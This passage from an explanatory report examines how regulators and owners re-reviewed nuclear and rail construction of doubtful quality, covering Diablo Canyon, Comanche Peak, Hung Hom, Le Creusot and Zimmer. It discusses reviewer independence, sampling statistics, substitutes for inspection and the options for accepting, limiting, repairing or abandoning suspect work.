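A review was already under way by then. Around the end of September, PG&E had asked Robert L. Cloud, who ran an engineering consultancy, to look for other errors in the earthquake design. An NRC official later told the commissioners that PG&E had made the request orally. On 9 October, NRC staff asked for an interim report on Cloud's findings before PG&E loaded any fuel.

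At a meeting on 3 November, a PG&E vice president, PG&E's outside lawyer and Cloud made statements that led the NRC to believe PG&E had not yet seen the results. PG&E sent the NRC a draft two weeks later. By then, Cloud's firm had given PG&E three earlier drafts, and PG&E's staff had commented on all of them. The NRC learned this with help from the offices of Congressmen Morris Udall and Leon Panetta.

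Investigators took sworn testimony from 25 people. Six of the 26 PG&E employees at the November meeting had known about the drafts, and two of those six admitted they had recognised the statements as misleading. Neither had told a supervisor or the NRC. Cloud testified that he had been talking about the version he was then preparing for the NRC.

Some of PG&E's comments would have made the report less critical of the company, but they were not necessarily wrong. The draft's paragraph on the plant's intake structure concluded that PG&E had given equipment suppliers no design information. One employee objected that PG&E had itself assessed the only equipment there in the top safety class, so it had nothing to send. The draft explained this on the next page, but he worried that people would quote the paragraph alone. The NRC could have judged whether his objection was fair by comparing the draft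 with his comment, but it didn't know the comments existed.

All five people at Cloud's firm who worked on the drafts swore that nobody had pressed them to accept the comments. Senior managers at both companies testified that sending drafts to a client was standard practice. Neither PG&E nor the NRC had given Cloud any real guidance on how to handle his findings. Cloud had considerable freedom over what to examine, because he had drawn up his own programme of checks, but he did not have the same freedom to publish, or at least nobody outside PG&E could be sure that he did.

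An owner needs a chance to correct factual mistakes in the review. A reviewer can allow this by sending each draft to the owner and the regulator on the same day and keeping every version with the comments on it. If the reviewer then drops a criticism, the regulator can see who asked for the change and why.

The NRC commissioners met to consider whether PG&E had made a material false statement and whether Cloud was still eligible to be an auditor. His firm stayed on, but Teledyne Engineering Services took charge of the programme.

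### Who counted as independent

In February 1982, the NRC's chairman, Nunzio Palladino, set out criteria for the reviewers in a letter to two congressmen. He put competence first, meaning knowledge and experience of the matters under review. He defined independence as the ability to give "an objective, dispassionate technical judgement" based only on technical merit. The firms also had to be reputable and to have had no involvement in the activities they would review.

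Putting competence first makes sense, because a reviewer who can't recognise an error will miss it however independent they are. But Palladino's rule on previous involvement was narrow, so a firm that had worked on one part of the plant could still review another. The criteria also contained no rule about who would see the findings first.

The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report related to the operation of Diablo Canyon* (1983) describes the programme that resulted. Under Teledyne's management, Cloud's firm checked the earthquake design and R. F. Reedy, Inc. checked quality assurance. Stone & Webster, a large engineering company, checked the rest of the design and later audited construction quality. When NRC staff doubted that the team knew enough about buildings and other structures, Teledyne brought in two professors who did.

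The reviewers had to declare possible conflicts of interest. At the NRC's request, Teledyne extended this requirement to managers and to past work for Bechtel, the engineering company that joined PG&E's side of the project in March 1982. NRC inspectors then checked more than three-quarters of the reviewers by reading their statements and CVs and holding confidential interviews. They found three people at Reedy who had worked for Bechtel recently or for long periods, but concluded that none still had a financial interest in the company.

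These checks could not remove the largest financial tie. In *Diablo Canyon Design Verification Program* (Eisenhut), an NRC licensing director described Teledyne as managing the programme for PG&E while serving as "the independent auditor". NRC approval made it harder for PG&E to choose a lenient firm, but a firm hoping for more work from a large utility still had a reason to please it.

The NRC dealt with private drafts by opening up the reviewers' contacts with PG&E. If reviewers gave PG&E any substantive information by telephone, they had to put a summary on file. They also had to tell the NRC and the plant's opponents about any meeting where they would discuss substantive findings, and let both attend. A reporter transcribed the NRC staff's own progress meetings verbatim for the public.

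The system did not keep PG&E from applying pressure. The NRC's staff saw PG&E's team argue in ways that could be taken as attempts to influence the reviewers, but judged that the reviewers had not given way. That judgement is reasonably good evidence about the meetings the staff attended. It is weaker evidence about a June 1983 meeting that the opponents' lawyer complained about, because the staff did not attend and relied on accounts from PG&E and the reviewers. The staff decided that PG&E's team had possibly behaved improperly at that meeting but had not affected the result.

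### From ten pipe analyses to the whole plant

Cloud's firm began with a small sample. The Independent Design Verification Program's *Interim Technical Report on Additional Verification and Additional Sampling* (1982) lists one building, ten piping analyses, 20 pipe supports, three runs of small pipe and various pieces of equipment. The firm had planned to choose the piping by contractor, so that the sample would cover each one's work. It dropped this plan after finding that the contractors had repeatedly reanalysed one another's pipes, so most pipes could no longer be assigned to a single contractor. For the second phase, the reviewers started with three systems: the backup water supply to the steam generators, the control room's ventilation, and part of the electrical distribution system.

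When a reviewer had a question that the documents didn't answer, the programme opened a numbered "error or open item" file and told PG&E. The two sides then exchanged information and visited the plant if necessary. If the question came from a misunderstanding, the reviewers closed the file, but only after verifying that the design met the licensing criteria. If the problem was real, they put it in one of four classes:

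| Class | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | Safety equipment exceeded its limits, and PG&E had to change the plant or how it would be operated |
| B | Safety equipment exceeded its limits on paper, but a more realistic calculation or a new test could resolve the problem |
| C | Someone had made a mistake, but the equipment stayed within its limits |
| D | The mistake did not affect safety equipment (the reviewers never used this class) |

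By the end of June 1983, the reviewers had opened 321 files. Each file meant only that somebody had asked a question, so the total was not a count of errors. The reviewers, not PG&E, decided when a question had been answered.

The files show how poor design control had affected the plant. Blume analysed the auxiliary and fuel handling building for earthquakes three times between 1971 and 1979, each time using the same building properties, which PG&E had calculated from the 1970 layout. In the meantime, builders had added ventilation buildings, slotted some of the joints and put in much more cross-bracing. A reviewer who checked only Blume's arithmetic would probably have missed the mismatch. Cloud's firm found it by recalculating the properties from 1982 drawings that it had checked against the building.

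About 30 files concerned differences between the pipes and their as-built drawings. Many of these differences had little effect, but one wrongly drawn support contributed to overstress in the pipe because of its location. In another case, engineers had left out the off-centre weight of a valve, which also led to overstress. These were two of seven completed analyses. Even if the seven had been a random sample, the true share of overstressed pipes could plausibly have been from about 4% to 71%.

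The reviewers didn't know how far some problems reached, so they proposed ten more checks, five by Cloud's firm and five by Teledyne, on kinds of piping they had not yet covered. Where they knew what to look for, they asked PG&E to do a complete search, reviewing all its piping drawings and every remotely operated valve. Cloud's firm would then check a selection of the corrections.

In early 1982, PG&E widened its own technical programme from checking a sample to reviewing the earthquake design of every safety-related structure, system and component. The wider programme accounted for most of the engineering work from mid-1982 and most of the resulting changes to the plant. From then on, the independent earthquake reviewers mainly checked PG&E's review.

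The larger programme examined far more of the plant, but independent reviewers saw a smaller share of the work directly. PG&E was right to stop relying on a sample that had produced such bad results. But the company whose controls had failed was now responsible for verifying most of the pipes, with help from Bechtel and selective checks by outsiders. The NRC had one further safeguard: Brookhaven National Laboratory did its own analyses of the annulus, some of the piping and some buried fuel tanks. These were valuable because PG&E's engineers took no part in them.

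The NRC's staff concluded in August 1983 that the outside programme had been professional and independent. The NRC invited the plant's opponents to comment on the reviewers' final report and the staff's evaluation before deciding on the licence. It restored part of the low-power licence later that year and found the verification programme sufficient in 1984, according to the state commission that regulates PG&E's prices (CPUC, 1988). The NRC completed its decision on a full-power licence in a further order in 1984.

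### A favourable outside review in Texas

Comanche Peak, a plant that Texas Utilities was building in Texas, had a more serious problem because people doubted the honesty of its records as well as their quality. The Texas Observer (1987) reported that workers for the builder Brown & Root and senior officials in the NRC's regional office had altered safety reports and harassed inspectors to give the plant passing grades.

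Before that, outside reviewers had given the plant a good report. In April 1984, the NRC sent an unannounced team of eight from a different regional office. The reviewers had no connection with the construction and could look at whatever they wanted. Eisenhut (1984), in *Board Notification*, sent their report to the commissioners. They concluded that the plant "is being built in a safe manner" and listed the management's positive attitude as a strength.

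Within a few months, the NRC was asking Texas Utilities to explain possible defects in the plant as part of a larger investigation. By January 1985, NRC staff had found a breakdown in quality assurance across the site, according to Trial Lawyers for Public Justice (1986), which represented the main local opponents, the Citizens Association for Sound Energy (CASE).

The April reviewers were independent, but they had only 11 days and a little over 800 hours for a huge site. They mainly assessed how well managers were controlling the work at the time. Part of their evidence came from management briefings and formal interviews with 28 inspectors, and some people who feared harassment may not have spoken freely. The reviewers warned in their report that it settled none of the existing allegations, but a reader who saw only the conclusion could easily have thought it did.

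### The owner's response team

Texas Utilities submitted its first plan for a Comanche Peak Response Team in October 1984. After criticism from the NRC, it issued a revised plan the next month, which its lawyer, Reynolds (1984), sent to the licensing board. The company replaced all the leaders of the individual reviews with outside consultants. It also added two outsiders to the Senior Review Team, which ran the programme, so that three of the team's six members were now outsiders. The other three were Texas Utilities managers, including the chairman, an executive vice president.

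The plan promised that the programme's "objectivity and credibility will be beyond question", but it allowed some of the company's own people to take part. A project inspector could do a reinspection if they had not taken part in the original inspection and outsiders re-checked a sample of the results. Project staff could also review records on similar terms. Only outsiders could carry out most new tests or certify the results.

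The outside leaders could decide the scope of each review and who would do it, and they had access to any part of the plant and any document they thought necessary. But their decisions on scope and staffing, as well as their reports, needed approval from the Senior Review Team, which was chaired by the owner's executive.

The largest review, ISAP VII.c, covered finished construction across the plant. ERC, an outside contractor, reinspected samples of accessible work that the original inspectors had approved. Where it couldn't repeat an inspection, it reviewed the documents.

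Tomlinson's *Report of Site Audit of CPRT Self-Initiated Construction Adequacy Program* describes how ERC chose the samples. ERC sorted the work into "populations" of similar items, such as 1,024 pieces of instrument equipment, 5,311 sections of cable tray and more than 66,000 pipe welds. It usually picked 60 items at random from each. If fewer than 60 of those belonged to systems needed to shut the reactor down safely, ERC added more until it had 60 that did. It expected to inspect 95 to 100 items in an average population. Only eight tanks were built on site, so ERC inspected them all.

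The plan's target was 95% confidence that at least 95% of each population was sound, which requires a random sample of 60 items with no defects. Even with that result, up to about 3,300 of the pipe welds could still have been bad. The additional shutdown items made the sample more useful by focusing more of the review where a defect would matter most.

NRC auditors were concerned that some populations mixed different kinds of work. Cable connections varied so much that a clean sample of one kind might be weak evidence about another, so ERC agreed to list the kinds separately and enlarge the sample where necessary. The auditors also pointed out that welders had used two methods on the pipes, and ERC agreed to include enough welds of each. Their concern about mixing stainless and carbon steel welds was less persuasive, because welders had qualified for both with the same test and the procedures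 differed very little.

The wider programme found that some inspectors had been certified without the qualifications that the plant's own procedures required, according to slides circulated with Noonan (1986), *Procedure for Review of Comanche Peak Response Team (CPRT) Results Reports*. Much as at Byron, the response team planned to re-check a sample of work by inspectors whose qualifications it could not confirm. For some types of work, including large pipes and cable tray supports, complete reinspection replaced sampling. The response team also recommended corrective action for some of the deviations it found.

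### Mistakes in the reinspection

The outside inspectors made mistakes too. In January 1986, NRC staff repeated some of ERC's inspections and got noticeably different results. The Senior Review Team stopped the hardware inspections and appointed five people to investigate. They found that some of the NRC's concerns were valid, but put the difference in error rates at about 1% and did not consider that unacceptably high. The inspections resumed later that month, after changes to the instructions and more training. ERC also had to redo work in populations with high error rates.

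The seriousness of a 1% error rate depends on what it is a percentage of. Suppose an inspector checks 10,000 features, 200 of which are defective, and misjudges 1% of all the features. If all 100 mistakes are missed defects, the inspector has missed half the defects. The figure that matters for a reinspection is the share of real defects it finds, which the response team did not report when it described the episode.

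The investigators also recommended telling everyone that complete and accurate inspections mattered more than the schedule. This fits CASE's account, in which Texas Utilities had confirmed the month before that inspectors had given in to production pressure. Even an inspector from an outside firm, who has no reputation to protect on the original job, may have a quota to meet.

When reinspectors found a departure from the design, engineers evaluated whether it mattered to safety. In September 1987, the NRC also pointed out weaknesses in these evaluations. In some cases, the engineers had treated missing documents as unimportant to safety or had not checked calculations properly. The response team reviewed the evaluations and revised a number of them, mainly to make them clearer or more complete.

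### The board's 14 questions

In April 1986, the plant's licensing board wrote 14 questions to go with the results of ISAP VII.c. They are a good test of any re-review. Among other things, the board asked for the checklists and any changes to them, the evidence that two inspectors would get the same answer, and disclosure of any conflicts of interest. It also asked whether managers had made important changes to draft reports, and how the team had settled any disagreements about them.

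Texas Utilities' *Answers to Board's 14 Questions* (1988) came almost two years later, after the team had finished its report. According to the answers, inspectors had repeated part of each colleague's work, and the team's leader had reviewed the resulting reliability figures every week. The answers also list five audits covering the plan.

Other answers leave more doubt. The board had asked whether the checklists covered fewer features than the construction codes required and, if so, why that was safe. The team replied that it had selected the features that could affect safety and had kept a record of those it left out. The reply explains how the team chose features but gives no engineering argument for any particular omission. The team also acknowledged that, when it wrote its checklists, it had not compared them with the original inspection forms. A comparison would have shown whether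 the second inspection was easier to pass than the first.

The response team said in one sentence that managers had made no substantive changes to drafts. It was almost as brief about conflicts of interest, saying that staff had examined their own positions under a formal procedure and that no conflicts existed. Both answers may be true, but the people who signed them had run the review, and the Senior Review Team, which endorsed the answers, included the managers in question. At Diablo Canyon, the NRC had obtained marked-up drafts and sworn testimony on the same issue, which were much stronger evidence.

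### Was Texas Utilities reviewing itself?

CASE's lawyers argued that the programme was not independent, because the outside consultants and the people who checked the quality of their work all reported through a team led by a Texas Utilities executive. CASE also complained that it had not received the checklists, so its technical advisers couldn't judge whether the inspections would find the faults they had reported. It wanted the programme to have hold points controlled by the NRC. Above all, it wanted Texas Utilities to reinspect the entire plant, because it thought a sample could not show the full extent of the breakdown.

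In CASE's best example, an ERC inspector discovered that someone had signed inspection reports in 1983 while his certification was out of date. The response team passed the matter to the plant's ordinary quality organisation. According to CASE, a supervisor there closed it by relying on a second certificate, which he had allegedly signed himself two years earlier. If that account is right, the ERC inspector's independence made little difference, because the supervisor who resolved the problem was judging his own paperwork.

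The company could reply that it had put outsiders in charge of each review, given them access to the whole plant and had their work audited. It also had to stay involved, because it was responsible for the plant's safety and would have to make any repairs. PG&E had done much of the re-checking at Diablo Canyon for similar reasons. CASE claimed that the programme had no quality assurance of its own, but ERC had told the NRC that it was working under its own quality assurance programme. That did not settle whether ERC's programme met Appendix B.

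These are fair answers to the charge that nobody independent took part, but they don't address the certificate or explain why an executive of the company under suspicion should chair the body that approved the findings. Texas Utilities could have kept responsibility for repairs while letting an outside firm decide when each problem was closed, as Teledyne did at Diablo Canyon. Having an outsider decide matters more when people suspect dishonesty, because managers who have pressured inspectors have something to hide from the next group, whereas a company that has lost track of its drawings may be glad to learn which ones are wrong.

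NRC oversight made up for some of this weakness. In August 1985 alone, five NRC inspectors and eight consultants spent 1,585 hours examining the response team's work, and the NRC recorded one violation and two deviations. Its inspectors also caught ERC's mistakes in January 1986. But The Texas Observer (1989) reported that the NRC told utilities in advance which areas its inspectors would visit, and that someone had posted photographs of the inspectors inside the construction area.

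### Time, money and what each review could establish

| | Diablo Canyon | Comanche Peak |
|---|---|---|
| Who managed the review | An outside firm that the NRC approved | Three company managers and three outsiders |
| What people doubted | Design control | Design, construction and records |
| First sample | Selected designs and systems | Usually 60 random items of each kind, plus shutdown equipment |
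| Who closed a problem | The outside reviewers | In some cases, the plant's own quality staff |
| Start | November 1981 | October 1984 |
| Outcome | Licence partly restored in 1983, programme accepted in 1984 | Main construction results in December 1987 |

Comanche Peak's review took much longer than its managers had expected. An early schedule called for the final reports on ISAP VII.c by April 1986. The Comanche Peak Response Team (1987) issued the revised version 20 months later, in five volumes of about 1,200 pages, with a separate 306-page evaluation of the combined results. The NRC's staff then assessed the work in a supplement that NRC's *Comanche Peak SSER 25* mentions. The first reactor did not get its operating licence until 1990.

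The cost of either review is hard to separate from the cost of repairs and delay, but delay can easily be the largest part. Suppose an owner has borrowed $3 billion at 10% interest to build a plant that can't yet sell electricity. Each year of delay costs $300 million in interest, while two hundred reviewers at $100,000 a year cost $20 million. At those prices, doubling the number of reviewers pays for itself if it saves a little over three weeks. Because delay is so expensive, an owner may also press reviewers to close files, so checking whether they own shares in the company isn't enough.

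In 1988, PG&E was still arguing before the California regulator about whether its spending on Diablo Canyon had been reasonable. The regulator accepted some of the NRC's statements without further proof so that the parties would not argue about them again. As a result, a weakness in the NRC's account could affect a decision about electricity bills.

The Diablo Canyon programme provided fairly strong evidence that the earthquake design met the licensing criteria. Outsiders had repeated some of the calculations, PG&E had then checked everything, and the plant's opponents had been able to watch many of the discussions. Design also suits this kind of review, because another engineer can repeat a calculation without trusting whoever did it first. The programme was less informative about construction, which Stone & Webster audited only selectively.

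Comanche Peak's response team only sampled some of the construction, and a clean result there could support only the conclusion that no large share of any population was defective. Complete reinspection of the large pipes and the cable tray supports could support a stronger conclusion about those items. CASE's legal case ended in July 1988, a month before hearings were due to begin, so its lawyers never cross-examined the response team on its 14 answers.

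## Work that can no longer be inspected, and how a re-review ends

The outside inspectors at Comanche Peak could directly examine much of the work they doubted. Inspectors cannot directly examine steel inside a concrete slab, or measure the toughness of a forging without cutting a piece out of it. At Byron, the owner judged hidden work by the visible work that the same Byron inspectors had checked. Where there is too little visible work for that, engineers need another substitute for inspection, and someone has to decide when it is good enough to close the case.

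### Substitutes for looking again

The most direct substitute is to open up a random sample of the hidden work. This shows what is there at the opened spots, and the sampling formulas give a limit for the rest. But every hole does some damage, so samples tend to be small. At Hung Hom station in Hong Kong, engineers cut into two finished slabs. Independent experts warned that holes in the underside of one were endangering workers and that reaching its deeper layers of steel would cause major disruption.

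A laboratory can also cut up and test an equivalent part. Areva, the French company that made the reactor vessel for the Flamanville 3 plant, found too much carbon in parts of the vessel's steel, so it tested similar vessel heads it had forged for other projects. Such tests can show how tough that kind of forging is, but not whether the original has a crack. The comparison also depends on both parts having been made in the same way. The evidence for that usually comes from the manufacturing files, so the method is weakest when those files are in doubt.

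Scanning with ultrasound, X-rays or radar can find the position of a steel bar or the size of a crack without breaking anything. It seldom shows how strong the material is, and its measurements can be wrong. Police at Hung Hom measured some bars directly and found serious discrepancies with the ultrasonic readings. An operator can guard against such errors by scanning a few pieces that a crew will then open and measure.

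Reanalysis depends on what engineers assume about the hidden work. A floor that needs 60 of its 100 bars passes if one engineer assumes that 30 are bad and fails if another assumes that 50 are, even though both do the arithmetic correctly. Engineers must base the assumption on a sample or other knowledge of the work, because they can't get it from the calculation.

Proof loading, like the pressure tests on gas pipelines, puts more load on the structure than it will carry in use. The test can't rule out later corrosion, and it is useful only if sound and weak work would respond differently. The experts at Hung Hom rejected a load test partly because the slabs were so thick that any bending would have been almost impossible to detect.

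### The connections at Hung Hom

The Hung Hom extension is an underground concrete box with two slabs, one above the other, between thick walls. Steel bars inside the concrete tie the slabs and walls together. Many of the bars meet in couplers, threaded sleeves that workers screw the ends of two bars into. In May 2018, about 18 months after the builders finished the box, news reports alleged that workers had cut the threads off bars instead of connecting them properly.

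The Hong Kong government appointed a commission of inquiry. Hartmann and Hansford (2020), in *Final Report of Commission of Inquiry into the Construction Works*, give most of the details that follow. MTR Corporation, the railway company managing the project, proposed an assessment in three stages, which a task force that included government departments oversaw:

1. Search the records for gaps in what they showed about the joints between the upper slab and the walls.
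2. Open up parts of the structure to compare the joints with the drawings, measure a random sample of couplers and look for other defects.
3. Calculate whether the structure, in the condition found, needed strengthening.

Engineers opened up 24 places where the upper slab met the walls, and eight did not match the latest drawings. A reanalysis based on those drawings alone would have misrepresented parts of the structure as built.

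One undocumented change had improved the station. Builders had cut down the top of the east wall and run continuous bars across it, replacing more than 80% of the couplers there in two areas of the station. MTR's staff overlooked this in June 2018, when the company told the government that about 23,500 couplers joined the upper slab to the walls and that the inspection records showed nothing wrong. Staff had compiled checklists from photographs and other secondary information, some of which certified couplers that did not exist. The checklists carried a note that they were retrospective, but the signatories had backdated them by more than a year.

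The engineers then selected at least 84 couplers at random in each slab.

| | Upper slab | Lower slab |
|---|---|---|
| Couplers examined | 102 | 99 |
| Valid measurements | 90 | 93 |
| Strength reduction assumed | 36.6% | 33.2% |

Of the 183 couplers with valid measurements, 48 (about 26%) were defective. Only five of those had bars with cut threads. Another five had uncut bars that nobody had connected, and most of the rest had bars that did not go far enough into the coupler. If investigators had looked only for cut threads, as the news reports suggested, they would have missed about nine-tenths of the defective connections.

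### From a failure rate to a strength reduction

To pass, a connection had to have at most two threads showing outside the coupler and at least 40 millimetres of bar inside it. Because the ultrasonic equipment could be wrong by 3 millimetres, the engineers accepted readings as low as 37 millimetres. That was generous, since a reading of 37 might mean a true length of 34 as easily as 40.

The next step was much stricter, because the engineers counted any bar that fell short of the limit as having no strength. Three of the four structural experts who later advised the commission thought that seven engaged threads, or about 32 millimetres, were strong enough. The fourth, James Lau, whom the government had engaged, did not dispute the strength of such connections but worried that they might stretch permanently under load and let small cracks form.

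The assumed reductions are higher than the 26% failure rate because the sample might, by chance, have contained fewer failures than were typical. For each slab, the engineers calculated the highest plausible failure rate, at 95% confidence, and reduced the assumed strength of its connections by that percentage.

In some places the load had to pass through connections on both sides of a coupler. If 36.6% of the connections on each side are bad, and the two sides are independent, the share of couplers with at least one bad side is 1 − 0.634 × 0.634, or about 60%. The engineers also allowed for a small sample on one side and arrived at 68.3%. They used this figure for the station's Area A, although nobody had opened anything up there.

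A joint passes the reanalysis if its spare strength is greater than the assumed reduction. Three engineering firms had calculated that the top steel had at least 40% spare strength where the upper slab meets the walls. With a 40% reserve, an ordinary joint can lose 36.6% of its strength and still narrowly pass. A two-sided connection with the same reserve would fail because its assumed reduction is larger.

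Some people argued that these figures were too high, and others that they were too low. An expert for MTR put the pass rate for ordinary connections at 88%, which implies a reduction of only 12%. Leung's *Sha Tin-Central link scandal* reported that the engineer Albert Lai thought MTR had wrongly assumed that the faulty couplers were randomly spread through the structure.

Lai's point could matter a lot. Suppose that one-third of couplers are bad and that a stretch of slab depends on 20 of them. If the faults are random, only about 4% of such stretches will have more than half their couplers bad. If a few careless workers made all the faults, one stretch in three could have no good couplers. In its own assessment, MTR noted a high percentage of bad connections "at the same location", which suggests some clustering.

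Many of the couplers, however, carry little or no load. Where the upper slab meets the walls, the bottom of the slab is always in compression, so the concrete pushes against the wall and the steel there does not have to hold the two together. The commission's expert, Don McQuillan, said every bottom coupler there could be defective without making the slab unsafe. Clusters of defective couplers would matter more at the top of the slab, but in two areas continuous bars had replaced most of the couplers at the east wall.

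### Strengthening and the verdict on safety

MTR and the government agreed on repairs. Crews would drill new bars into the joints and thicken the slab along about 65 metres of Area A, and drill more bars into about 60 metres of the east wall. They would also seal leaks and make up for missing shear links, the vertical bars that tie a slab's top layer of steel to its bottom layer. McQuillan warned that the drilling could cut through good bars, so MTR planned to drill pilot holes to locate them.

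Three of the four experts, including McQuillan, considered the station safe as built. Lau considered it neither safe nor fit for purpose without the repairs. All four agreed that it would be safe with the repairs, and the commission based its final verdict on that agreement. The commission did not decide whether the repairs were necessary, although it had declared in February 2019 that it was sure the box was safe. It wrote that later evidence had not changed this finding. It also held MTR and the main contractor, Leighton, responsible for serious deficiencies in management and supervision.

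Roger Bayliss, an MTR director, was reassured that the station had stood for two to four years without signs of distress, the South China Morning Post reported. Years of service were poor evidence in the San Bruno pipeline case, but they are better evidence here because the station box had already borne its heaviest load. That was during construction, when the upper slab was in place but the lower slab was not yet there to brace the walls. Trains and passengers would add less than 10% to the existing load. However, two to four years is too short to show much about corrosion in a station designed to last 120 years. The commission recommended regular visual inspections of the most highly stressed areas for perhaps five years.

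### The missing forms next door

In January 2019 the government announced that many inspection forms were missing for the station's approach tunnels and the sidings where trains park. MTR could not produce 764 of the 1,479 forms the contract required for the steel and for the last check before crews poured concrete. Engineers had arranged inspections by telephone or WhatsApp and promised to fill in the forms later, but often didn't.

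Photographs, site diaries and messages helped confirm nearly all the essential inspections in the tunnels, though not in the sidings. Hartmann and Hansford called such records "second best" evidence. They can show that an inspector came, but not how careful the inspection was. At several joints in the north tunnels, workers had tried to fit bars with straight threads into couplers with tapered ones, and inspectors apparently let this pass. One joint soon leaked, and crews broke away the concrete, found the unconnected bars and repaired the joints.

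For the rest of the tunnels and sidings, the engineers didn't open up a sample of couplers but applied the 35% reduction from the station's lower slab, even though workers in the sidings had mostly had better light and easier access. On this assumption, about 150 metres of the walls meant to contain a derailed train had too little spare strength, so MTR strengthened them. Three of the experts thought this unnecessary, and McQuillan pointed out that the soil between the walls would absorb much of the impact. The 35% figure was probably too pessimistic, but without measurements from the sidings, nobody could show by how much.

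### The files at Le Creusot

Hung Hom's engineers could cut into the structure they doubted. The review of heavy steel parts from the Le Creusot forge in eastern France began with the paperwork instead, because many of the parts were already inside working reactors.

After the carbon problem at Flamanville was discovered in late 2014, the French nuclear safety authority, ASN, asked the Areva subsidiary that owned the forge to review its manufacturing quality. The first review went back only to 2010, and ASN judged it superficial and insufficient, according to Nuclear Engineering International. ASN told the company to go back to at least 2004, when the forge made its first parts for Flamanville.

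In April 2016, the company reported irregularities in the manufacturing checks on about 400 parts it had made since 1965, about 50 of which appeared to be in service. According to ASN, the files contained inconsistencies, modifications or omissions in manufacturing details or test results.

ASN's *Manufacturing quality at Creusot Forge* treats this file review separately from the search for other parts with excess carbon. Both were necessary because reviewers can't find excess carbon in a file if nobody measured it, and a carbon test won't reveal that someone changed a strength test result.

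By mid-June 2016 EDF, which runs France's reactors, had assessed 79 of the 80 irregularities then known to affect them and concluded that none of the 79 affected safety, according to ASN's *Irregularities detected in Areva's Creusot Forge plant*. The other concerned a steam generator at Fessenheim 2, a reactor that EDF had shut down on 13 June to investigate. ASN then suspended the steam generator's test certificate, according to NucNet's *Unplanned Events*. The forging of the generator's lower shell had departed from the expected process. ASN lifted the suspension in March 2018, and the reactor restarted the next month.

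By then the count had grown to 87 irregularities in operating reactors, 20 in equipment for Flamanville 3, four in containers for transporting radioactive material and one in a steam generator awaiting installation at Gravelines 5, according to ASN's *Areva NP's Creusot Forge Plant*. World Nuclear News' *Steam generators the subject of ASN attention* reported that ASN had picked out 23 of the 87 as potentially the most serious and cleared 21 of them.

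The company also began reviewing its whole archive, about 6,000 files from 1965 to 2013, according to De Clercq. ASN tied this work to the reactors' refuelling shutdowns. According to ASN's *Review of manufacturing files for components produced on the Le Creusot sites* (2017), EDF had to submit each reactor's results at least two months before its planned restart, and ASN would not allow the restart until it had analysed them. The first 12 reactors, due to restart that autumn, had a shorter timetable. ASN also extended the review to cast parts and important non-nuclear parts from the same sites.

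Reviewers found 601 deviations, about 50 per reactor, in the files for those 12 reactors. The earlier search had found 89 irregularities across all the operating reactors. The later count included any departure from technical, contractual or regulatory requirements, or from the forge's own rules. The difference therefore shows how much a narrower search can leave out, not that falsification was far more common than people had thought.

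The schedule gave EDF a strong reason to finish on time, because a reactor that can't restart earns nothing. But a reactor with a late refuelling date could run for many months before anyone finished reviewing its files. The full review was due to continue until the end of 2018.

### Zimmer: a plant of "indeterminate quality"

The William H. Zimmer nuclear plant in Moscow, Ohio, was about 98% complete by one NRC commissioner's estimate when the agency halted its construction on 12 November 1982. NRC's *Order to Show Cause and Order Immediately Suspending Construction* (1982) describes what led to the halt.

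In early 1981, workers and a whistleblower support group made allegations that led to an NRC investigation, which found violations of 12 of the 18 criteria in Appendix B. The owner, Cincinnati Gas and Electric, paid a $200,000 penalty for false quality documents and the harassment of inspectors, and agreed to check the finished work through a Quality Confirmation Program.

By the end of September 1982, that programme had found about 4,200 cases of work or paperwork that did not meet requirements, and the company had decided what to do about only 800 of them. Welders might have used carbon steel rod on stainless steel pipes. About 2,400 feet of small pipe had questionable heat treatment. Some welds were so rough that their ripples could hide flaws on X-ray films.

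Some weld inspectors in the re-verification programme lacked proper certification, so the company had to stop one task and train them. NRC inspectors also found that people had altered and added to quality records without authorisation, more than a year after the original scandal.

Crews were also reworking about 70% of the structural welds before reviewers had finished assessing those welds and the surrounding steel. The NRC feared that the crews were welding over bad metal and would have to redo the repairs. Such repairs can also destroy evidence, because reviewers can't easily tell how common flaws were once welders have covered them.

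The commissioners concluded that the plant was "of indeterminate quality" and stopped all safety-related construction, including repairs. Before work could resume, the company had to:

- hire an outside organisation, acceptable to the NRC, to review how it managed the project
- send the NRC every draft of that review at the same time as the company received it, a rule that would have prevented the dispute over drafts at Diablo Canyon
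- submit a new plan for verifying the construction, with an audit by an outside firm that had not done the work it was auditing
- use the results to plan the remaining construction and repairs

Two commissioners dissented. John Ahearne agreed with the demands but would not have stopped work immediately. Thomas Roberts called the order precipitous and mainly punitive. He argued that the company's programme was succeeding in finding defects, that most of the NRC's inspection findings concerned procedures rather than hardware, and that the company had offered much the same remedies two days earlier. He was right that finding 4,200 problems is partly a sign of good checking. But about 3,400 of them were unresolved, so nobody knew how much of the finished plant would have to be rebuilt. The 98% completion estimate measured how much crews had installed, whether or not the work had been shown to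 be sound.

Zimmer's owners gave up on nuclear power at the plant in January 1984. They had spent about $1.7 billion, and finishing the reactor could have cost roughly as much again, with no guarantee of a licence. They converted the plant to coal, which let them reuse much of the equipment outside the reactor without proving the quality of the reactor's welds and pipes to the NRC. The coal plant opened in 1991.

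In May 1984 the NRC agreed that the company could end its quality assurance programme, but expected it to keep all the quality documents until the agency allowed it to dispose of them.

### Four ways to close a case

An owner can accept doubtful work as it is, accept it with limits, repair it or abandon it.

To accept work as it is, the owner needs new evidence to replace the lost record, or a calculation showing that the work would be safe even if the doubts were justified. At Hung Hom, about 4,000 tonnes of steel bars, or 7% of the total, went into the structures without the required laboratory test. The commission accepted them because all the steel had satisfactory manufacturers' certificates and every sample tested had passed. That is a good argument if the untested bars were like the tested ones. They would not be if someone had kept a bad batch away from the laboratory, but the commission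 attributed the missed tests to poor communication.

Acceptance with limits makes sense when the work is safe now but might not stay safe, or when it can safely do only part of its job. The owner has to know how quickly the work could deteriorate and whether anyone could detect this in time. In October 2017, ASN accepted the Flamanville vessel on condition that EDF inspected its bottom head during service. Nobody had shown that similar inspections of the upper head were feasible, so ASN allowed that head to be used only until the end of 2024. Construction delays then took up most of that time, and ASN moved the deadline to a later shutdown. A time limit is easier to defend if it counts the years of operation that cause the wear rather than calendar years.

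To make a repair, the owner has to know where the bad work is or strengthen everything that might be bad. Someone then has to inspect the repair and record it reliably, or the same doubts will arise about the repair.

An owner can abandon work without any proof that it is dangerous. Suppose that finishing and verifying a plant costs F, that it has a probability q of winning approval, that it would then be worth V, and that the best alternative use of the site is worth S. The owner should continue only if

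q × V − F > S.

If F is $1.5 billion, q is 70% and V is $2.5 billion, continuing is worth $250 million, and the owner should convert the plant if conversion is worth more. The formula excludes money already spent, so being 98% complete is a reason to continue only if the last 2% is cheap. The last 2% was expensive at Zimmer because F included the cost of finding out what was wrong with the work already done.

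### Is reanalysis an excuse for bad work?

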